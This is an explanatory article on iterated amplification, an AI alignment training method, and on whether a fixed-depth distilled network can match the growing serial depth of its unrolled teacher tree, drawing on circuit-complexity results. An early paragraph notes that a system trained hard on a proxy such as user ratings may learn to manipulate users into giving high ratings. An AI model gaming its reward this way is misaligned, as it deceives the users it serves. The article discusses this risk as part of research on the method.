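# Whether each round of iterated amplification gives the distilled model only one level to absorb

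## How iterated amplification works and what depth means

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training a machine-learning system to do tasks that a person can neither perform nor judge alone. It trains a fast neural network to give the same answers as a slower system made up of a person and several copies of that network. Copies of the improved network then go into a new slower system, and the training repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method and tested it on five small algorithmic problems. A long-running doubt about the method concerns depth, because a network with a fixed number of layers must eventually give answers that a very long process of reasoning produced.

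The proposal starts from the need for a training signal, a way to tell how well a system is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label images for a system that learns to recognise them. Nobody has an equivalent signal for designing a transit system or setting economic policy, because one person cannot take in the whole problem and the results arrive years later. Developers tend to use an easily measured proxy instead, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained hard on such a proxy may learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

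Iterated amplification builds the missing training signal from small tasks that people can do. It assumes that people can split a large task into smaller parts, and that they can do very small instances unaided. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates both assumptions with defending a computer network. A person who could never do the whole job can still split it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The same person can also decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

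### The training loop

In the usual notation, H is the human overseer, X is the fast model, and Amplify^H(X) is the two working together. X is the student and Amplify^H(X) is the teacher.

Suppose H receives a question Q. H writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help answer it, and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. H reads A₁ and writes Q₂, which another copy of X answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the answers into a final answer A. Training then adjusts X to produce A directly from Q, using only such question-answer pairs, without the subquestions in between. Copies of the improved X then answer H's subquestions for the next batch of questions.

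At first X answers at random and gives H no useful help, so the teacher is in effect H alone. H can still answer some easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, uses the example of a personal assistant, in which H gives one copy of the model the team's meeting schedule, another the client's lunch order and a third the client's budget. The group is slower and uses more compute than a single copy, but it makes better decisions. The next model learns to reproduce those decisions quickly. H and H's abilities stay the same throughout, and only the helpers change.

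A round is one amplification followed by one distillation, the step that trains the student on the teacher's answers. Rounds are an idealisation. In the 2018 implementation, question answering and training happened at the same time, so the teacher improved continuously along with the student. That implementation also trained a second model, H′, to imitate the overseer's choices of subquestions and final answers, because training the student, X, required far more answers than an expert could reasonably supply.

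### The unrolled tree

Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final student approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

For example, suppose the overseer, H, can only add two numbers. In the first round the helpers are useless, so H adds pairs of numbers alone, and the student learns to add pairs. In the second round H receives lists of four numbers, asks two copies of the student to add one pair each, and adds the two results. The student learns to total lists of four. In the third round it learns to total lists of eight in the same way.

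Replacing every copy of a student with the teacher that trained it, until only H remains, produces the unrolled tree. It has one question at the top (the total of eight numbers), two below it (the totals of four) and four at the bottom (the totals of pairs). H answers each of these seven questions with one addition. Ought, a non-profit that studied this kind of decomposition, likewise said in a 2018 talk that each step of amplification makes the tree one level taller. Its researchers accepted trees far too large for anyone to run because they expected learned models that need little compute to replace them eventually.

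This tree has a size of seven but a serial depth of three. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Four people could add the four pairs at the same time, two could then add the results, and one could add the last two sums. Adding more people would not reduce the number of stages below three.

The chain is short only if the subquestions are independent, and often they are not. One of the 2018 tasks concerns a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. A typical question is where item x ends up after eight applications of the rule, written σ⁸(x). H asks where x is after four applications and gets the answer y, then asks where y goes after four more. The second question includes y, so nobody can write it until the first is answered. The helpers'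 questions split in the same way, so all seven questions in the tree form a single chain.

The table counts one step for each question answered, with two subquestions per question.

| Rounds | Questions in the unrolled tree | Serial depth if subquestions are independent | Serial depth if one waits for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 1,023 |
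| r | 2^r − 1 | r | 2^r − 1 |

Accumulated depth is the serial depth of the unrolled tree after a given number of rounds. It grows by one step a round in the independent case and roughly doubles each round in the dependent case. Both cases occur in the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Besides permutation powering, which is dependent, they used a wildcard search, where the task is to sum a function over every six-bit string that fits a pattern with blanks. H fills the first blank with 0 and then with 1, asks for the two sums and adds them, and neither sum depends on the other. Christiano and colleagues consider it an advantage over human organisations that the copies need not work in parallel, since many tasks may be hard to divide among people working simultaneously.

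Accumulated depth is the depth of one way of reaching an answer, and a shallower way may exist. Ought gives an example in which the overseer sums a list one number at a time. Eight numbers then take seven additions in a row, although the tree of pairs needs only three stages. The permutation also has a shallower route. The first stage works out where two applications send every item, all at once. The second combines that table with itself to get four applications, and the third combines the new table with itself to get eight. This takes three stages instead of eight consecutive lookups, but each stage handles all 64 items. A shallower computation that gives the same answers is called a shortcut. Some problems have no known shortcut, but because others have one, a deep tree does not by itself prove that the question needs a deep computation.

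### Layers and passes

The student is a neural network, which computes in layers. Each layer combines the numbers that the previous layer produced. A pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. The 2018 student was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had six layers for reading the facts of a problem and three more for working on the question. A small additional network then wrote out the answer symbol by symbol. Training changed the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the layers, but not the number of layers.

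Layers are a rough unit of depth, since one layer may contain many operations in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead. It treats the network as a circuit and measures the longest path from an input to an output. Its worked example is a network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units each. The first hidden layer takes one step to multiply and one to apply a simple threshold function. The second takes one step to multiply, two to add four numbers in pairs and one to apply the threshold function. The output takes one step to multiply and two to add, so the longest path has nine steps.

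The same arithmetic shows that width adds little depth. If each hidden layer had 1,024 units instead of four, the path would lengthen from nine steps to 25, and every extra step would come from adding up longer lists of numbers. The network would be 256 times as wide but less than three times as deep. The units in a layer all work at once on the previous layer's output, so a wider layer does more in parallel, but no unit can use a result from another unit in the same layer.

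Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make the point with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Extra processors help with an easy puzzle, where many blanks can be filled independently, but they sit mostly idle on a hard one, where each blank depends on others, even if the total work is the same. An enormously wide network could in principle make up for a lack of depth by storing an answer for every possible input, but for the permutation task it would need entries for about 10^89 permutations of 64 items. The exact limits on networks of fixed depth are a question for complexity theory.

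Researchers have found a trained network in which one reasoning step uses the result of an earlier one. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) examines a transformer that reads statements leading from A to B and from B to C, and must then identify where A leads. The first layer prepares the statements, the second finds B, and the third uses B to find C. A chain of k lookups done this way needs k + 1 layers. In theory the task can be done with fewer layers, but training tended to produce this sequential method even for two lookups. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order in another trained model, where layer 5 marks the transition between the two lookups and the probability of the final answer begins to rise only after that layer. The evidence comes from translating the network's intermediate states into word probabilities, which makes the order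 plausible but does not prove that the later layers perform the second lookup.

### Writing as a source of depth

A language model can get past the limit of a single pass by writing a chain of thought, which is text it produces for itself before answering. It produces one token (a word or a piece of one) per pass, then reads that token back along with everything before it on the next pass. A result from the last layer, once written down, is therefore available to the first layer of the next pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a standard transformer has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can put a computation through as many as 50,000 layers in sequence, compared with 50 before the first word of its answer if it writes no reasoning.

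*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that in openly available models, the depth of computation available between one written token and the next closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. It also reports a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in the depth of their computation. Some experimental designs avoid this limit by feeding internal states back into the network instead of written tokens. Ordinary distillation changes the weights but not the architecture, so a student has the same depth per pass after thirty rounds of amplification as after one.

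The teacher is deeper than the student for much the same reason that a chain of thought is deeper than a single pass. Each copy of the student writes out its answer, H reads it, and H can then ask a question that depends on it. Training leaves out these intermediate steps, so the student learns to go straight from question to answer. In the permutation example, the teacher in the third round only has to join two four-step moves that the current student can already make. The student it trains must then cover all eight steps without writing down any intermediate results.

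This leaves two questions that are easily confused. The first is how much each round requires the student to learn beyond what it could already do. The second is whether the final student can produce, in one pass through the layers it started with, the answers that the unrolled tree reached through its whole accumulated depth.

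## The argument from the training procedure

In every round the student imitates a teacher that is only a little better than it is. The student learns to do without one level of decomposition at a time and is never trained to reproduce the whole unrolled tree at once. A network that can absorb one level may therefore seem able to absorb the next in the same way.

The one-level argument is an interpretation of the training procedure and has no canonical statement. Christiano and colleagues supply its premises but draw no conclusion about levels. They write that each iteration performs only a single step of decomposition, and only to generate training data. They make this point to distinguish the student from recursive model architectures, in which the network itself has a recursive structure.

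### One level at a time

Xₙ is the student after n rounds. The teacher in round n is H working with copies of Xₙ₋₁, and training moves Xₙ towards the teacher's answers. If H asks three subquestions, the teacher needs three answers from Xₙ₋₁ and four decisions from H, who writes the three subquestions and then combines the answers. This amount of work is the same in every round. In the 2018 experiments, one run of the teacher took between three and ten calls to the student and the model of the overseer.

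The gap between teacher and student can be small. Christiano and colleagues call the teacher "modestly smarter" than the student and point out that the collaboration does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together perform 10% better than one copy alone, the student still has something to learn from them. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary with Christiano's comments, explains that amplification raises a system's ability by some amount *a* and distillation lowers it by *d*. The round is worthwhile if *a* is greater than *d*, so the new student can fall short of its teacher as long as it beats the previous student.

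H's part also looks easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues observe that splitting a question with the student's help is strictly easier than answering it without that help. The way of splitting may also be the same in every round. In the permutation task, H always halves the number of applications, with one extra step for odd numbers, so a student that has learned the rule for eight applications needs no new idea for 32.

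The student also does not have to copy the tree. Training discards the decomposition, and Christiano and colleagues expect the student to generally learn a different procedure, which may use heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together. None of the decompositions in their five tasks would make an efficient recursive algorithm. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that a student could end up stronger than its teacher by compressing what the teacher does. He adds that significant compression of this kind is necessary for a leading developer to use the method without losing its lead.

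The teacher also changes gradually, because iteration runs alongside training. Christiano comments in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that iteration should take no longer than training does. In the 2018 implementation, the network that answered H's subquestions used an average of the student's weights over about 1,000 batches, which kept it close to the current student. But the questions got harder in jumps. Whenever the student reached 85% accuracy, the training program made the problems larger, and accuracy dropped. Christiano and colleagues describe this schedule as unrelated to iterated amplification, since ordinary training on correct answers also needed one.

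### What the new student has to compute

H can ask Xₙ₋₁ three questions and read the answers, but Xₙ receives only the original question and cannot call Xₙ₋₁. If Xₙ needs those three answers, it has to produce them inside its own layers.

The new student starts training from the old student's weights, but those weights carry out their computation only once per pass. If a four-step move in the permutation task already takes every layer, a second move starting from its result would need the same layers again. The new student therefore inherits the ability to make one four-step move, but not two in a row.

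The one-level argument is persuasive partly because "one more level" describes the training target, meaning the answers that the student learns to reproduce and how the teacher obtained them. But the function that the student computes goes from the original question to the final answer without a helper. A reader's comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes this function by its full history. If H always consults two copies of the current model, and the first model is useless, the model after n rounds is in effect imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. Leaving aside the errors that build up over rounds, "imitates a teacher one level above the last student" and "imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people" describe the same function.

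Suppose someone trained a new network with the same layers on the data from the tenth round. If every earlier student had imitated its teacher perfectly, that data would be identical to data people had produced by working through the whole unrolled tree. Whether some setting of the weights can reproduce those answers in one pass is the same for the new network as for one that has been through nine rounds. The earlier rounds cannot create such a setting, but they may well help training find one that exists, because a network that already answers easier questions has a better starting point.

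Claims about the method's limit tend to rely on assumptions that remove this problem. Hubinger writes that imitating the amplified system leads in the limit to HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised, massive tree of people who consult one another. He specifies in a footnote that the limit requires infinite training data, training time and model size. A model of unlimited size can in principle hold whatever the tree computes, but a student with a fixed number of layers is not guaranteed to.

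### An illustrative example with 60 layers

For illustration, with invented figures, suppose that the student has 60 layers and that a model of H, also with 60 layers, makes each of H's decisions in one pass. H asks three subquestions in sequence, because each depends on the answer to the one before. One run of the teacher then takes seven passes, four for H's decisions and three for the student's answers, which makes 420 layers in sequence. The new student has to give the same answer in one pass of 60 layers.

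The next teacher also takes seven passes, because each of its helpers answers in one. But each helper now stands in for a process of seven passes. Let S(n) be the number of passes in sequence after n rounds, counting every helper as the teacher it learned from. The starting student answers in one pass, so S(0) = 1. Each round then runs the previous process three times and adds H's four decisions:

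S(n) = 3S(n − 1) + 4

Adding 2 to both sides gives S(n) + 2 = 3(S(n − 1) + 2), so S(n) + 2 triples every round, and S(n) = 3ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. After ten rounds, that is 3¹¹ − 2 = 177,145 passes, or about 10.6 million layers in sequence.

If the subquestions are independent, H can write all three in one pass, the helpers can answer them at the same time, and H can combine the answers in one more pass. The recurrence then becomes S(n) = S(n − 1) + 2, so S(10) = 21, or 1,260 layers.

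| Round | One teacher run, subquestions in sequence | Unrolled tree, subquestions in sequence | One teacher run, subquestions at once | Unrolled tree, subquestions at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 passes | 7 passes | 3 passes | 3 passes |
| 2 | 7 | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 79 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 177,145 | 3 | 21 |

The argument that each round gives the model only one level to absorb relies on the columns for a single teacher run, which stay the same in every round, while the doubt about depth comes from the columns for the unrolled tree. Both sets of figures are correct, but they agree only in the first round.

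The argument resembles a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds at the start and that if it holds in one case, it holds in the next. The claim here is that 60 layers are enough, and it is true of the starting student. The induction also requires that if 60 layers are enough for the old student, 60 are enough for the new one. But the training procedure guarantees only that 420 are enough for the new student, because 420 layers could carry out the teacher's seven passes one after another.

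A real system could differ from the example in either direction. It could make many more passes, because a subquestion or an answer usually contains many tokens and a language model makes a pass for each. But the student may need only a few of its 60 layers for an easy question, which leaves some to spare.

Spare layers would be enough for the first few rounds. In a very favourable case, the starting student needs one layer to answer its questions, and each of H's decisions also needs one. A network that carried out the whole tree inside itself would then need one layer at the start, seven after the first round, 25 after the second and 79 after the third. It would run out of its 60 layers in the third round, and tripling them to 180 would allow only one more round. If the subquestions were independent, the requirement would grow by two layers a round, and the original 60 layers would last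 for 29 rounds. When the subquestions depend on one another, an early success is therefore weak evidence about later rounds, since the student may have been using up its spare layers.

Smaller steps would not remove the problem either. Christiano and colleagues' 10% figure refers to performance, but suppose each round also added only 10% to the accumulated depth. Reaching 177,145 passes would then take 127 rounds instead of ten. The student would have very little to add in each round, but after the last one it would still have to match the same accumulated depth in 60 layers.

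Accumulated depth can also keep growing after the answers have stopped changing. In the 2018 shortest-path task, which uses a network of 64 points, H looks for the first step on the shortest route from x to y by asking the student that same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and if both candidates are possible first steps, H keeps the closer one. Because answering the question involves asking it again, the decomposition never ends, and the unrolled tree gains a level in every round of training even though the correct distances stay the same throughout.

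*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a similar end point, called a fixed point, for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system whose network learns to predict the moves that a slower search selects. After enough iterations, the network can learn nothing more from the search. Accumulated depth is a serious obstacle only for questions that need the later levels and have no shallower solution.

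### What the argument still needs

The one-level argument does show that the training signal, which iterated amplification was designed to supply, need not run out. As long as H and the helpers together do better than one helper alone, the teacher's answers are worth learning from.

Even with a usable signal, the student may not be able to keep learning from it, because the distillation loss d can change from round to round. A student with spare layers may lose little of what its teacher gained, but one that already uses all its layers may lose more, until d is as large as the gain a and progress stops. A teacher that is only 10% better is easy to nearly match, but even a small loss can cancel that improvement.

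Progress could stop in two ways, and comparing the student with its teacher would help distinguish them. At a fixed point, amplification no longer improves on the student, so the two perform equally well. If the student lacks the depth to match the teacher, the teacher stays better however long the student trains. Such a gap would not prove that depth was the cause, since too little data or a poor training method could also produce it.

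The argument depends on the unstated premise that a network can repeat the same compression when it is already using its layers. By analogy, a worker may well learn to do two days' work in one, but after ten such doublings the worker would be doing 1,024 days' work in one. The first doubling is weak evidence that the tenth is possible, because by then the worker will already have used the easiest savings.

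A student that fell short of its unrolled tree could still be useful. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* expects the finished student to compete with conventionally trained systems on running costs, because it is just a learned model trained in an unusual way. A conventional network with the same layers has the same depth limit. Christiano's comments in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* define success similarly, as a model at least as good as any that developers could train directly with the available data, computation and methods. By that standard, the student need not match an arbitrarily deep tree.

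Amplification places one extra demand on the distilled model. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions must cover all the subquestions that H might ask, as well as the questions people care about, and that this mixture affects how the model allocates its capacity. A conventional system can train on just the questions people care about. Christiano expects developers to train many separate systems with narrower skills, partly because this uses capacity better. A narrower system would have more weights available for each kind of question but no more layers.

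A student with fixed layers could keep up with its teachers in two ways. One is to find shortcuts. Suppose H totals the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by asking for the total up to 999 and adding 1,000. The unrolled version takes 999 additions in a row. Multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same total, 500,500, in two operations. A student that found this formula while learning short sums could use it for long ones. Later rounds would then add almost nothing to its work, because one shallow rule would replace the entire tree and the student would not have to compress its predecessor's computation again each round. Shortcuts would support the one-level argument in general only if they existed for the questions that matter and training found them. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some functions provably have no shortcut that fits in a fixed number of layers.

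The other way is to store answers. If earlier training has left the answers to H's three subquestions in the student's weights, the student can look them up instead of working them out. If each lookup and each of H's decisions takes one layer, the teacher's seven steps would take seven layers in the tenth round, just as in the first. This could work for subquestions that come up repeatedly, such as the usual cost of maintaining a kilometre of tram track, but not for a fresh instance, meaning a question about data first supplied with it. For example, if someone draws a new permutation of 64 items at random and asks where it sends an item after 32 applications, no earlier round can have stored the answer.

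## Theorems about what a fixed-depth model can compute

Circuit complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science concerned with how deep a circuit must be to solve a given problem. Its results apply to the student because one pass of a transformer is a shallow circuit, whatever its weights are.

### One pass as a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit consists of gates that compute on bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of a single length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n and ask how size and depth grow with n.

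TC⁰ is the class of problems that such families solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means that one limit on depth holds for every n, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A gate may read any number of inputs. AC⁰ is defined the same way but without majority gates. In NC¹ each gate reads at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard ordering, in which TC⁰ contains AC⁰ and NC¹ contains TC⁰.

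Besides the chain and the tree, *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a third way to combine inputs, a single wide gate. It has depth one, but it works only if the answer depends on counts alone. TC⁰ contains some problems that people solve in many steps, including sorting, multiplying, dividing and adding up n numbers.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of a transformer lies in TC⁰ if the network stores each number with about log n bits, where n is the length of the question. In each layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. Majority gates can add up the terms of that average in constant depth, and the number of layers is fixed, so a longer question makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for networks that use the same number of bits per stored number however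 long the question is. One pass of such a network lies in AC⁰, because its averages are too imprecise for counting.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues turn this into a limit on accuracy. They fix a depth d and an exponent s and consider every circuit with depth at most d and at most nˢ gates. The ceiling of a task is the highest accuracy that any of these circuits reaches on questions of length n drawn from a given distribution. Both d and s must be fixed before n, because for any single length a large enough circuit could list every answer.

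If the ceiling stays below 1 for long questions, whatever d and s are, some of the accuracy on the task requires serial computation. On the most extreme tasks, the ceiling falls to chance.

In their central lemma, He and colleagues prove that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is still a shallow circuit, even if each run can read the results of earlier ones. The proof works by placing the circuits for the passes one after another. Seven passes of a 60-layer network make a circuit seven times as deep as one pass, but its depth still does not grow with the length of the question. The lemma also covers answers of several tokens, which take several passes, as long as the number of tokens is fixed.

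The bound covers every possible setting of the weights, so it holds however the model was trained. A schedule of amplification rounds can therefore help a student get closer to the bound on a task but can't help it exceed the bound.

He and colleagues draw the same conclusion about internalisation, which trains a model to answer without writing the steps it used to write. Such a model answers in one pass, so it is subject to the same bound as a model that never wrote any steps. Distillation in iterated amplification also removes written steps, so the bound applies to the distilled model too.

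They also prove a limit on how closely a shallow circuit can imitate a model's chain of thought. If the model is 90% accurate with its chain and shallow circuits can reach at most 20%, then the chains that any shallow circuit writes must differ from the model's own by at least 0.7, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. No training method can therefore compress the chain for such a task into a fixed number of tokens, or of hidden states passed back into the network, without losing accuracy. Steps that do not build on earlier steps can be removed without this loss. Filler tokens, which carry no intermediate results, make a pass wider but add no depth.

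### A constant number of rounds

Suppose that training always stops after ten rounds, however long the questions are. In the earlier example with sequential subquestions, the unrolled tree then takes 177,145 passes, or about 10.6 million layers. This depth does not grow with the length of the question, so the tree is a constant-depth circuit. The student and the tree both lie in TC⁰, so the TC⁰ bound does not determine whether the student's 60 layers can compute what the tree's 10.6 million layers compute.

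Answering that question requires lower bounds on the number of layers, which are hard to prove for circuits in general. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) avoids this difficulty by using the fact that tokens in decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models, cannot attend to later tokens.

Their task is to apply L functions in sequence. One can picture a journey of L legs, with a timetable for each leg. A timetable takes the current station and the traveller's choice of train and gives the next station:

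next station = timetable(choice, current station)

The first leg involves no choice. The prompt lists the timetables from the last leg to the first, followed by the starting station and the traveller's choices.

Chen and colleagues prove that a network with L layers cannot solve this task unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length n. A network with L + 1 layers can solve it with a width that grows only as a power of log n. The proof does not rely on any unproven assumptions.

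The task is hard because the timetables come before the traveller's choices in the prompt. The tokens that describe a timetable cannot attend to those choices, so they cannot compute in advance where their leg will lead. Only the tokens at the end can trace the journey, and each layer lets them get information from the timetables one more time. The proof constructs, layer by layer, a large set of possible timetables for the remaining legs that all send the same information to the end of the prompt. After L layers, this set still contains timetables that lead to different final stations. The network gives the same answer for all of them, so it must be wrong for at least one.

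This is a proven counterexample to the inductive step in the one-level argument. Suppose a student with L layers can follow journeys of L − 1 legs. Its teacher can follow L legs by querying the student for the station after L − 1 legs and looking up one more timetable. The teacher is only one level above the student, but no setting of the student's weights can match it on long prompts unless the network is also made much wider. With a chain of thought, one layer is enough if the model writes down each station.

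The result depends on the type of network. An encoder, in which every token can read every other, needs only about log L layers for the same task. So *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* does not show that the journey itself needs L stages of computation. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) notes that the bound does not cover networks with cross-attention, in which one group of layers reads the output of another. The 2018 student had separate layers for the facts and the question, so the theorem may not cover it either.

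At realistic sizes the bound is empty. It excludes only networks in which the number of attention heads per layer, multiplied by the size of each head and the bits per number, is at most

n^(2^(−4L)).

For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, this is the 256th root of a million, or about 1.06. For a network with 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, the product is 65,536. The theorem would rule out a two-layer network of that size only for prompts of at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with 1,234 digits. For 60 layers, the prompt would have to be far longer.

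*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions, but the proof applies only if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) shows that storing numbers with unlimited precision does not remove the one-layer limit. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the multi-layer bound to networks that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a substitute that needs less computation. It shows that even a very large number of linear-attention layers cannot make up for missing ordinary ones.

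*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a bound for state-space models, which carry a running summary from token to token. This bound weakens much more slowly with depth. To compose L + 3 functions on N values with L layers, d²p must be at least some constant times N/L³, where d is the summary's dimension and p is its precision. With ten layers and a million values, N/L³ is 1,000. Adding four layers reduces the required dimension to one. The bound does not apply to transformers, because they can look back at any earlier token.

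The theorem of Chen and colleagues also doesn't cover the simplest kind of lookup chain, where each step depends only on the previous result. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), an unconditional bound for that task in multi-layer transformers appears to be an open problem. The paper gives a conditional argument, based on permutations of five objects, that a transformer generally needs more layers for longer chains.

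### Rounds that grow with the question

Five objects have 120 permutations. Half of them are even, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them. These 60 permutations form a group called A₅, since performing one after another always gives one of the 60. A list of n of these permutations is called a word, and the word problem of A₅ is to find the single permutation that results from performing all of them in order.

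The problem suits iterated amplification because H only needs to combine two permutations, and can split a longer word in half, like the lists of numbers in the adding example. Each round doubles the length of word that the student learns, so a word of n permutations takes log₂ n rounds. A word of 1,024 permutations takes ten rounds and produces an unrolled tree with ten levels.

The two halves are independent, so accumulated depth grows by only one step a round, the slower of the two rates in the table of rounds. Even this growth is too fast for a fixed-depth model if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of A₅ is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a family of TC⁰ circuits that solved it would give constant-depth circuits for everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

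A₅ is hard because it cannot be broken down into groups where order does not matter. In such a group, like addition on a clock face, the result depends only on how often each element appears, which majority gates can count. Some groups where order does matter can be broken down into a fixed number of these groups, so their word problems are also in TC⁰.

Partial success is no easier on random words. Guessing is right one time in 60, and the ceiling falls to that level as words get longer. He and colleagues prove this by disguising a word. They choose random permutations h₀ to hₙ and replace each gᵢ in the word with

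hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ,

where the exponent −1 means undoing a permutation. When someone combines the new word, each h in the middle cancels with its inverse, and only the two at the ends remain. Anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can remove them and recover the original result. But the disguised word is completely random. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random words, copies of it could process many disguises of one word in parallel, and the pattern of their answers would reveal the result. The added steps take only constant depth, so a slight advantage on random words would yield a shallow circuit for every word.

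The ceiling also depends on the distribution of questions. If almost every word contains at most three permutations that move anything, a shallow circuit can find and combine them, so it is right nearly all the time. The same group then has a ceiling close to 1, although there are still some words the circuit can't solve. A student that does well on typical questions may therefore still be unable to match the tree on the hardest ones.

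In a real run, the failure would also spread to the teacher. If a model of H makes H's decisions, each teacher is a fixed number of passes through fixed-depth networks, so by the lemma about constant passes it is a shallow circuit too. Suppose the student becomes unreliable on words longer than m. The next teacher can handle words of length about 2m by splitting them, but it cannot handle 4m, because its helpers would receive words of length 2m. If no setting of the student's weights handles 2m, further rounds bring no progress. The teacher stays one level ahead of the student, and this lasting gap would distinguish a lack of depth from a fixed point. The unrolled tree can exceed the ceiling only if every student matches its teacher.

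A model that can run repeatedly escapes this limit. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 280 adjustable parameters that evaluates logical formulas by applying the same layer repeatedly. Given ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the first pass evaluates the two inner brackets and leaves (1 AND 1), and the second pass gives 1. The network relies on fully bracketed formulas and on a component designed to track how deeply the brackets are nested. Trained only on formulas with one or two levels, it learned a rule that works on formulas of any depth. But each pass removes exactly one level, so a formula with d levels still takes d passes.

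A student could instead write a short chain of thought. Li and colleagues prove that T written steps let a constant-precision transformer compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. If the number of steps grows only in proportion to log n, the transformer still can't compute anything outside AC⁰, even though the tree for A₅ has only about log n levels. Each level of the tree produces many intermediate results at once, but a token carries only a few bits. A conjecture by He and colleagues is that a transformer needs at least about n/log n written tokens to solve the A₅ problem reliably.

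### Shortcuts that use one layer per round

Other theorems show that transformers can answer questions in far fewer layers than the obvious procedure has steps. *Transformers learn shortcuts to automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) proves one such theorem for automata, which are simple machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. Simulating an automaton directly on T symbols takes T steps, but *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) reports that a transformer can do it with about log T layers. Each symbol acts as a rule that gives the next state for every current state. The network can merge neighbouring rules in pairs, then merge the results in the same way, until one rule covers the whole input. Some automata need even fewer layers. Li and colleagues note that transformers of constant depth can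 add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.

Sanford and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated lookups in a sequence of letters. For the sequence baebcabebdea, one lookup starts from the final a, finds the previous a and reads the letter after it, which is b. A second lookup starts from that b, finds the b before it and reads the next letter, c. Following k lookups one at a time takes k steps, but a transformer with

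⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers can do it, where the brackets mean rounding down. The network needs only one attention head per layer, and its internal size does not grow with the sequence. The saving comes from the same kind of doubling as in the shortcut for repeated permutations. Once every position has found where one lookup leads, each further layer can join two jumps into one that is twice as long.

The shortcut also appeared in training. Sanford and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters with up to 16 lookups. Four layers handled up to four lookups, five handled eight and six handled 16, as the formula predicts. The networks' attention patterns also resembled those in the proof.

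This helps iterated amplification, but it only partly supports the one-level argument. Suppose that each round doubles the number of lookups, because H asks one copy of the student to make half of them and another to continue from there. The second copy cannot start until the first has answered, so the accumulated depth roughly doubles each round, whereas in the A₅ problem it grows by only one step. With the shortcut, the student needs only one extra layer per round. It can do 1,024 lookups, the result of ten doublings, in 12 layers, and 60 layers would be enough for 58 doublings. The number of layers needed still grows with the number of rounds, so a student with a fixed number of layers will eventually have too few.

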